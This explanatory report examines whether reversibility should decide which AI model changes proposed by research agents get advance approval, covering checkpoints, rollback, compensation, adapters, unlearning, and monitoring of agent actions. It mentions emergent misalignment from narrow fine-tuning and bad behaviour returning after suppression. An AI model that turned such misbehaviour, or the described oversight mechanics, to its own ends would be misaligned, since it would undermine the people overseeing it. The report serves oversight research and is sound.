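# Reversibility and rollback as criteria for approving AI model changes in advance

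## Advance approval and case-by-case review of model changes

Companies that develop AI models constantly retrain them, reword their instructions and open them to new users. AI systems now propose many of these changes and carry out a growing share of them, so each company needs a rule for which changes a person must review first. For example, an AI research agent, a model that uses tools and can plan and carry out hours of work, might send three requests to the human team that oversees it. It proposes to fine-tune the company's chat model on 20,000 corrected answers to tax questions, to add two sentences to the model's system prompt, and to release the improved model to the public. The team must decide which of these requests need its approval.

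Many engineers would require sign-off only for the release, because they could restore an old prompt or model but could not recall a published model. Whether that instinct makes a good rule depends partly on what each request would change.

### The parts of a model that can change

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine what it produces from a given input. To train the model, a program gives it an example or a task, scores the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The program repeats this a very large number of times. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. During training, engineers save copies called checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the weights at one moment and sometimes also the training state, which is the data needed to resume the run from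 that point.

Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. The tax run would produce new weights, and the old model would still be available if somebody kept the checkpoint. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, a run aimed at tax answers can also change how it handles medical questions or how readily it refuses requests.

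The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to give the model its role and rules. Editing it can change the model's behavior a good deal without changing the weights. For that reason, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents the model can search) as parts of an AI system alongside its weights. A model change is therefore any alteration to a model's weights, to its surrounding software and instructions, or to who can use it.

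The agent's request for a public release concerns who can use the model, but it could mean two things. The company might offer the model as a service, where customers send text to the company's computers and the weights stay there, or it might publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight release). The team should ask which the agent means before discussing anything else.

### From experiment to staff to customers

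A change usually begins as an experiment. Researchers, or an agent, fine-tune a copy of the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and compare the new checkpoint with the current version. If the new one does better, the company may move it to internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available only to the organization that develops it. Staff then use it for real work. The company releases it to customers after that, often starting with a small share of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the same stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and closely monitors their behavior during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misbehavior at scale once outsiders have access, with review points between the stages.

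Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that staff use is a low-risk trial. The most advanced systems exist inside the company first, where they may have different safeguards and permissions from the versions customers get. The company also has a strong incentive to use them for its most valuable work, especially AI research. A fine-tuned model used only by staff could still write the training code for its successor.

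### Two forms of approval

Advance approval, or pre-authorization, is standing permission to make any change in a defined class without a person reviewing it first. For example, a team might allow agents to fine-tune any copy of its chat model inside a sandbox, using data from an approved list. People still use judgment, but only once, when they decide which changes the class includes.

In case-by-case review, people decide whether to approve a particular change before it takes effect. OpenAI uses this kind of process for its most advanced models. An internal advisory group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

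Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated review in which the company's Claude model checks proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Such a check may be very good, but if no person also decides on the change, it counts as advance approval with a machine check attached, and someone must have judged beforehand that the check is sufficient.

Both forms have drawbacks, and the obvious one for case-by-case review is delay. A team that can examine 25 changes a day and receives 40 falls 15 further behind every day. After 20 working days it has a backlog of 300, and a new request waits 12 days. Faster agents make this worse. Suppose a change takes ten hours, two of them human review, and agents become ten times as fast at the other eight hours of work. The change now takes 2.8 hours, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the agents' work took no time,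 the two hours of review would limit the speedup to five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that has not sped up caps the pace of the whole. Anthropic cites the law to describe its own situation, in which human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Review also takes up the attention of people the company needs elsewhere. Anthropic sees the remaining human advantage as judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. A company would want people with that judgment as reviewers, but reviewing a two-sentence prompt edit leaves them less time to spend on a release. Their skill may also decline. When Anthropic studied how AI was changing its own engineers' work, some of them worried about losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

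Under advance approval, every bad change that fits the class takes effect and does harm until someone undoes it, a period called its exposure time. A badly drawn class can let the same mistake through repeatedly. Case-by-case review stops some bad changes, but how many depends on how carefully reviewers check. For example, if 20 in every 1,000 changes are bad and reviewers catch 60% of them, they stop 12. If haste cuts the catch rate to 20%, they stop four, though all 1,000 changes still have to wait for review.

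Real catch rates are hard to find. The closest evidence is a retrospective analysis by Anthropic, which found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. All of those bugs had got past the company's engineers and its other safeguards at the time. Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms, so it is hard to say how much human time such a reviewer would save.

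### Why the choice matters now

When people made nearly all model changes themselves, their working speed limited how many changes needed review, but that limit is disappearing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and Anthropic said its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Claude also takes part in experiments, training data preparation, and safety audits of models.

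The prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of edits, and this complicates comparisons. Anthropic had given a narrower figure for May 2026, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and said the typical engineer's output in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. Part of the difference between eight and 45 may arise because 45 is an average, which a few people running large teams of agents can raise well above the typical engineer's output. Even the eightfold increase is troubling for approval, because reviewers would need eight times as long to read the code if each line takes as long to read as it did in 2024.

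Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Its main finding was that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company extracted about 15,000 model development tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from the research organization Epoch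 AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leading" corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. No measured work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher.

The 26% describes how people and models divide tasks, not decisions, and a model that leads the work on an experiment does not gain the authority to release the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Those people will face more such decisions if research speeds up, as it seems to be doing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusually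 deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

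About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL. An automated system screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of its more than one billion decisions that month, about one in 47,000 was a block, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines what agents have already done. According to IT之家, it flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

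If people had screened that month's decisions instead, at ten seconds each, the work would have required more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. Model changes were surely a small fraction of those decisions, which also included agent actions such as opening a file or running a test. Still, for single actions, Anthropic already relies on something close to advance approval, and human review beforehand is the exception. The open question is how far to extend that arrangement beyond an agent's single commands, to fine-tuning runs, prompt edits or releases.

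### The proposal

Under one approach, an AI developer gives advance approval only to model changes that it can cleanly undo. A person reviews all other changes case by case before they take effect.

A change is reversible, roughly, if someone with the power to do so can restore the earlier state within a stated boundary, time and cost. By this definition, the prompt edit can go ahead without individual review, and so can the agent's tax run if the company keeps the earlier checkpoint. An open-weight release needs someone to sign off first. A hosted release is harder to classify because the company can switch off the service but cannot take back answers that customers have already acted on.

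As a complete sorting rule, the proposal makes two claims, and a developer could accept either without the other. The first is that reversibility is enough for advance approval, so nobody needs to examine a change first if the company can undo it. The prompt edit casts doubt on this. Suppose the two new sentences lead the model to give dangerous advice for six hours before anyone notices. An engineer can restore the old prompt in a minute, but that doesn't help the people who already followed the advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is also hard to reconcile with the claim. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), even though they can keep the earlier checkpoint on disk throughout such a run.

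The other claim is that irreversibility alone is enough to require review, so a person must look at any change the company cannot undo. Trivial changes make this claim harder to defend. For example, a company that publishes the weights of a tiny model it trained for a programming tutorial can never recall them, but it is hard to see what harm a review would prevent.

The word "only" in the proposal means that a person must review irreversible changes. It doesn't mean that every reversible change may skip review, so a developer still needs a further test to decide which ones may. Reversible changes probably make up most of what a research agent will propose.

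## What it means for a change to be reversible

A developer that wants to pre-approve reversible changes needs a test for telling which ones they are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer one for AI agents that change files, databases and access rights, and it carries over well to model changes. On their account, an agent or a person can restore an earlier state exactly only under three conditions:

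- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is to undo the change can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A system can easily meet one condition and fail the others. For example, an audit log may record exactly what an agent deleted without providing a way to restore it.

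In the earlier example, an agent wants to add two sentences to a chat model's system prompt. If the team keeps its prompts under version control, the old wording is saved in full. Whether the agent can restore it depends on the agent's permissions. The company might let the agent edit prompts in the sandbox but allow only an engineer to publish one to the live service, in which case only the engineer can restore the live prompt. The remaining condition depends on who has used the edited prompt. No outsider has used it in the sandbox, so the agent can restore the earlier state exactly there. On the live service, the edit fails the test as soon as one customer reads an answer produced with it.

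This edit easily met the rough definition given earlier, but only the sandbox version passes the stricter test. Taken literally, the condition about outsiders would exclude nearly every change to a model that has customers. A developer can soften the condition by limiting which effects count, but then has to state the limit.

### Boundary, actor, deadline and cost

Nobody can judge a claim of reversibility without knowing what has to come back, who brings it back, by when, and at what cost.

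The boundary determines what must be restored. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo commands on a database, they compared its tables and rows before and after, and ignored the file's layout on disk. Some such limit is unavoidable, because clocks and logs keep changing even when everything else is restored. But a developer could cheat by choosing a convenient boundary. Every prompt edit with a saved original is reversible if the boundary includes only the prompt's text, while hardly any live edit is reversible if it also includes what customers did with the answers.

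*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which is the text it is working from, and the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point by cutting off everything after that point, but it can only partly restore the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments and deletions.

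Whether a change is reversible depends partly on who has to reverse it, because permissions differ. A rule for agents should specify whether the agent itself or an on-call engineer must be able to reverse the change.

The deadline for reversing a change often comes from a storage policy. If a company deletes old checkpoints after 30 days, a fine-tuning run that was reversible in March can be irreversible in May, even if nobody has touched the model since. Cost also limits reversibility. A team can realistically reverse a change if rebuilding the lost model costs $200, but if it costs $20 million, reversal is possible mostly in theory.

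An action's name alone is not enough to tell whether it is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held an unsaved draft in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the draft in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

### Severity, detection and containment

Reversibility and severity of harm are separate grounds for review, though people can easily confuse them. An engineer could quickly undo a prompt edit that had already led to six hours of dangerous advice. A released tutorial model could be harmless even though nobody could recall it.

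Being able to detect a problem also doesn't mean it can be undone. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulated a robot arm pushing a cube near the edge of a table. In one of the hardest settings, its detector scored 0.976 at predicting falls, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cube still ended up out of reach in about 95% of trials, with or without the software meant to prevent it, because the arm could not get in front of a sliding cube. In fine-tuning, a problem can be reversible but go unnoticed. A run might make a model slightly worse at drug doses, and nobody restores the saved checkpoint because nobody has noticed the change.

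Containment can make a change reversible. When Shaik and Venkataraman put a tray just below the table edge, the cube left the table as often as before, but it always landed within the arm's reach. A sandbox can similarly limit the effects of a model change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change can be reversed. If an agent overwrites the only copy of a checkpoint inside a sandbox, nothing outside is harmed, but the checkpoint can't be recovered.

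### Restoring, compensating and stopping

When the old state can't be restored exactly, it may still be possible to make up for the effect of a change. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long database job into a series of short transactions, T1, T2 and so on, so that other users' transactions could run in between instead of waiting for the whole job to finish. The programmer pairs each transaction with a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and C2 for T2, which undoes its effect in meaning but need not return the database to its old state. If someone aborts the job after T3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order.

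Their example is a customer booking seats on several flights. If the system crashes after reserving three of five seats, the booking process stops, but the three reservations remain unless compensation cancels them.

The same distinction applies to an AI agent that leaks a password during a test. Switching the agent off stops it, but the leaked password still works. Replacing the password compensates for the leak by making the old one useless. Restoration is impossible because nobody can make the people who read the password forget it.

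Garcia-Molina and Salem took a broad view of what people can compensate for. A second letter can explain a mistaken one, and a stop-payment message can cancel a check, though they conceded that firing a missile may be impossible to undo. More recent authors disagree about sent messages. Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. Neither rule fits every case, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule is the safer default for approving changes in advance.

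Compensation can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that a bug in a compensating transaction can leave the system unable to finish the job or back out of it. They suggest keeping alternative code ready or having a programmer repair the fault by hand. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends writing each step so that repeating it does no harm, and warns that compensation logic is specific to each application. A developer that relies on compensation therefore has to design and test it separately for each kind of change.

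Making the agent more capable doesn't remove these costs. Zhai and colleagues prove, in a few lines from their definitions, that once an agent has taken a compensable action the user no longer wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. Developers can reduce that cost only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

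### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agent actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, each with a suggested policy. The table's last column applies their criteria to model changes and related work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act | Reading an evaluation log |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Editing a sandbox prompt after saving the old text |
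| R2, compensable | A known action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Overwriting an experimental model that the team can cheaply retrain |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | Changing which staff can use a model |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act autonomously | Publishing a model's weights |

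An action takes the class of its worst effect, and any action the system doesn't recognize counts as R4. A developer can move some actions down to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the original class applies. R3 automatically includes changes to access and credentials, so changing who can use a model would need a person's approval unless the developer had documented a reason for lowering the class.

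To try out the scheme, Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. They put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, only 31 (15%) were restorable, while 115 (57%) were irreversible. This gives some reason to doubt that most of what a research agent proposes will be reversible. However, the registry counts tools rather than how often agents use them, and it covers areas such as payments, browsers and code hosting, which are not closely related to model training.

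The labels are also unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rating 148 and leaving two undecided. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The match rate was much lower for R1, where the review confirmed only one of the 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable.

Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change (the boundary) and who could undo it (the actor). Sufi approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for most of the sample, so the review was not independent, and the paper does not treat the 51% match rate as a measure of accuracy. Still, if labels diverge this much within one small project, separate teams at a large company will probably agree no more often unless their rule spells out those assumptions.

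Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how often their system would have paused for approval. In the 1,209 runs that contained no attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Sorting by reversibility therefore would not have saved reviewers any time. The reversibility system did better against attacks, pausing the harmful action in all 29 cases that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. That advantage came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak out.

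Blocking actions outright has mixed effects on an agent's work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that, before an agent takes an action, searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The filter scores the sequence from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. On simulated airline customer service, the filter raised the average task scores of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18, but the model with the best airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the filter may have improved safety in some cases where scores fell, but the experiment can't show by how much.

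### When undoing erases later work

Undoing a change by restoring the old state can erase what other people have done in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem noticed this problem in their airline example. Say a flight has 100 reservations when a customer books a seat, and four more people then book. If the customer cancels and the system restores the old figure of 100, the count loses four valid reservations. The compensating transaction, which undoes the booking, has to subtract one from the current 105 instead.

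Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in files. In their tests an agent edited a text file and, in some cases, another writer then edited it too. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the other writer's work every time. A second procedure restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so in those cases it left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept a later change to a different paragraph, but it too left the file as it was when both edits changed the same line.

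Their test of Git, a version-control program, had a more alarming result. An agent made a commit (a recorded set of changes) and a contributor added another on top. The undo command then removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. With SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the row. The database now matched its starting state, so a check that compared only before and after would have passed.

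Some undo commands did not fully restore the earlier state, even when nobody else had done anything. Undoing a commit in the middle of a merge lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Deleting one type of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind.

The same thing could happen to a prompt. An agent adds its two sentences on Monday, and an engineer adds a warning about drug interactions on Tuesday. When a colleague restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, this removes the warning along with the agent's mistake. The longer a change stays in place, the more work people build on it, which is a good reason to set short deadlines for reversal.

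Waghmare and Sufi chose their test cases by hand and ran them on small local files, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. They did not test simultaneous edits, crashes, expired backups or withdrawn permissions. They also acknowledge that users need clearer guidance on how to tell deliberate disclosure from an incidental notification. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that a change can have an undo command and still not be reversible.

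### Reachability

Research on reinforcement learning offers a mathematical version of the definition. A policy, in this field, is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A step is reversible if some policy would return the system to its earlier state with high probability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

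R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all possible policies. The discount γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever getting back. A smaller γ penalizes slow returns. For example, with γ at 0.9, a guaranteed return in five steps scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

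Because of the maximum, R describes the best possible actor, who may be far more able than the agent or engineer who has to do the restoring. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) makes the definition more practical. It defines a degree of reversibility within a set number of steps, which acts as a deadline, and a version for a particular policy, which fixes the actor.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to do their tasks without needless damage. They proposed a penalty based on relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. This penalty grows as the agent does more damage, whereas a simpler penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be the same whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. In a room with three vases, each either whole or broken, there are eight possible states. Breaking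 one vase puts four of them permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8, while breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 7/8.

Using the starting state as the standard causes another problem, similar to that of the erased edits. In one of their simulations, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent whose goal is to keep the starting state reachable takes the sushi away. They therefore compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing, which is also a better target for rollback. An engineer who undoes Monday's prompt edit wants to remove the agent's two sentences but keep Tuesday's warning.

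This comparison also needs care. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break because it would have broken without the agent. They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and counting the delayed effects of both. They also prefer a penalty to a ban, since some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Human review of irreversible model changes similarly allows the ones worth making.

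Calculating reachability exactly requires a complete model of the environment, which real systems rarely have. Grinsztajn and colleagues showed that software can estimate it by learning to put events in chronological order. If one event always comes before another, the steps between them are probably irreversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that this method looks only a fixed distance ahead, so it misses slow returns to an earlier state, and that it applies one threshold to every situation. They replace it with a continually updated estimate and add an explicit rollback step. Shaik and Venkataraman found that the order of events also can't distinguish an object at rest from one that is permanently out of reach, because once a dropped object lies still on the floor, each moment looks like the next.

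Their own solution works only in simulation. It saves the simulator's complete state, tries a range of ways to recover, and then restores the saved state. If every attempt fails, it labels the state irreversible. A developer could similarly rehearse the rollback of a model change in a sandbox before granting advance approval, although a rehearsal can't include what real customers would do.

Shaik and Venkataraman also show how small risks add up. If each step has a probability ε of being irreversible, the chance of getting through t steps without an irreversible one is (1 − ε)ᵗ. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the changes a developer approves in advance turns out to be irreversible. The chance that 1,000 such changes are all reversible is about 37%. If agents make that many changes a month, the developer should expect roughly one a month that it cannot undo.

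## Restoring earlier model weights

The agent's tax training run should be one of the easiest model changes to undo, because engineers can save an exact copy of the old weights and reload it. But the old weights also need the right software and prompts to behave as they did before. And by the time anyone restores them, the new model may have written data and code that the company relies on.

### What to save and how to restore it

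An engineer needs the first four items in this table to get the old model answering questions again, and all seven to continue its training from the same point.

| Saved item | What it does | What happens if it is missing or different |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the output for a given input | Nobody can restore the old model exactly |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered pieces a model reads | The old weights receive the wrong numbers |
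| System prompt and settings | Set the model's role, rules and degree of randomness | The old weights give different answers |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the company's computers | Rounding differences can change some answers |
| Optimizer state | Holds running averages that shape the next weight update | Training takes a different path |
| Position in the data | Records which examples the run has already used | The run repeats or skips examples |
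| Random-number state | Fixes shuffling and other chance events in training | Training takes a different path |

*CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-disease model that had to be trained in limited sessions on a shared service, so its developers needed to stop and resume training without altering the experiment. The saved state included the learning-rate schedule and a fingerprint of the configuration. The software wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and moved it into place only when complete, so a crash could not leave a partial checkpoint that looked valid.

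Saving all this takes few resources compared with training. In *Goku* (2025), a project to train video-generating models, saving a model with 8 billion weights across thousands of processors paused training for less than four seconds. At two bytes per weight, such a model takes up 16 gigabytes. A common optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, which at four bytes each would add 64 gigabytes.

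Suppose staff have used the tax model for a week when someone notices wrong answers about pensions. An engineer stops it and loads the old weights, tokenizer, prompt and settings into the software that ran them before. The engineer computes a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the hash recorded when the team saved the checkpoint. If the hashes match, the weights are right, but the prompt or software could still be wrong. To check those, the engineer runs a fixed set of test prompts and compares the model's probabilities for each possible next word with the ones on record.

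*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses a stricter check for resumed training. Before measuring anything, the researchers run the same training branch twice from the same seed and require the weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. They also guard against a bug in which a restored model can share memory with the checkpoint it came from, so that the next training step changes the checkpoint too. Keeping a copy on disk that the agent cannot write to would prevent this.

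If nobody kept the old weights, the developer might try to recreate them by repeating the original training, but this usually gives a similar model, not an identical one. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round after nearly every calculation, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different processors add in different orders, and the tiny differences grow over a long training run.

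Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by forcing every type of processor to add in the same order and by fixing the sequence of training data. Ordinary data-loading software changes that sequence when the number of processors changes. *Zephon* (2026) addresses the same problem by merging every machine's position in the data into one checkpoint, so a run can resume on more or fewer processors. But few developers train this way, and copying a file is far easier than recomputing it.

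### Overwriting weights or adding an adapter

Full fine-tuning overwrites the model's weights. Developers can instead freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to the originals. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, each adapted block of weights becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original block of weights, B and A are two thin blocks of new numbers, r (the rank) is the length of their shorter side, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. An engineer can undo the change by removing BA, which leaves the original W₀.

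Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that adapters are reversible in a way that overwritten weights are not. He measures this with a recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over all possible outputs y, where P(y) is the original model's probability and Q(y) is the other model's. Konduru averages D over a fixed set of prompts. An RF of 1 means the original behavior has fully returned on those prompts, and 0 means the attempted recovery restored none of it.

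For example, a tax question might have two possible answers, yes and no. The original model assigns yes a probability of 90%, the fine-tuned model 60%, and the model after an attempted recovery 80%.

D(original, adapted) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

D(original, recovered) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

RF ≈ 1 − 0.037/0.226 ≈ 0.84

This overstates the recovery because D shrinks faster than the gap between the probabilities. The probability of yes has moved only two-thirds of the way back. RF can also be negative, although Konduru states that it lies between 0 and 1. If the attempted recovery had pushed yes down to 50%, RF would be about −0.63. Konduru also scores prompts individually, because an average can hide one prompt on which the old behavior never returned.

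Konduru's main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. Removing the separate component reduced the divergence from the original to below one millionth, which gave an RF of 1. Altering the weights directly left divergences of 0.169 to 14.7 in the smaller model and 0.355 to 15.6 in the larger one, depending on the size of the alteration. He reports an RF of 0 for both models in this case.

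These numbers have problems. In another table, Konduru reports recoveries of 30% and 40% for the same two models under direct weight changes, and 10% for a 7-billion-weight model that he doesn't mention when describing the setup. He also reports values of up to 9.63 for a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which by his definition cannot exceed about 0.69.

The bigger problem is that the RF of 0 follows from the design. Konduru assumed that nobody had kept the original weights, and he restored nothing in the direct-alteration test, so the "recovered" model was the altered one. In the adapter test, the original weights remained frozen and served as a checkpoint. He also shows that loading an exact copy of the old weights gives zero divergence. His irreversibility result is therefore mostly a warning to keep the original weights, and a developer that saves them can undo full fine-tuning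 just as exactly.

Adapters still have practical advantages. They take little space, and a team can sometimes remove one change without erasing later work. But if an agent trains one adapter on Monday and an engineer trains a second on top of it on Tuesday, removing Monday's adapter leaves Tuesday's in a combination that nobody has tested. And if someone merges an adapter into the weights to simplify serving, then deletes the original, the team can no longer easily undo the change.

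### Why more training is not an undo

A developer without a checkpoint might try to train the unwanted change away. Researchers have studied this most closely in machine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. After this training, the model often seems to have forgotten the data, but the effect tends not to last.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on a model with 6 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the material it was meant to forget. One method, which penalized correct answers on that material while keeping other outputs close to the original model's, lowered the score to between 66% and 71%. A single round of fine-tuning on the same material then raised it to about 77%.

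That test was severe because it retrained the model on exactly what it was supposed to have forgotten. Recovery was slower when Xu and colleagues retrained it on related or unrelated data instead. Repeated unlearning sometimes did cause lasting loss, but usually by badly damaging the model's other abilities too. They found only one case that looked like permanent, targeted forgetting.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that removed knowledge returns because unlearning may make the unwanted outputs less likely without removing the structure that produced them. Training on a related topic can then make those outputs likely again, even if the new text contains none of the deleted examples. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested withstood attempts to reverse them with 200 fine-tuning steps of eight examples each. Reapplying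 the unlearning update restored part of the effect, so a developer that controls the weights could reapply it after each training run.

Unwanted behavior can also return. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers realigned such a model by training it further on secure code. This result is encouraging, but the extra training produced a new model instead of restoring the earlier one. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that blocked the misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the bad behavior gradually returned as training continued, even with a strong penalty against it.

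It is still unclear how permanent these changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that its conclusions about reversibility depended heavily on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between misaligned and realigned behavior.

A developer that relies on retraining should at least test how long the repair lasts. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes checking whether the unwanted behavior is gone, whether it returns after more training, and whether the model has kept its general abilities. For the second check, the researchers train the model either on the data that first caused the behavior or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. Retraining is a form of compensation because it offsets the change. The old checkpoint never contained the change, so it has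 no suppressed behavior for later training to revive.

### What the changed model leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint fixes the model but not the work the changed model did in the meantime. Suppose staff used the tax model for two weeks. It wrote 5,000 examples for a future training set, merged 30 pieces of code, and rewrote some questions in a safety test. A team also dropped a promising experiment because of an analysis the model produced.

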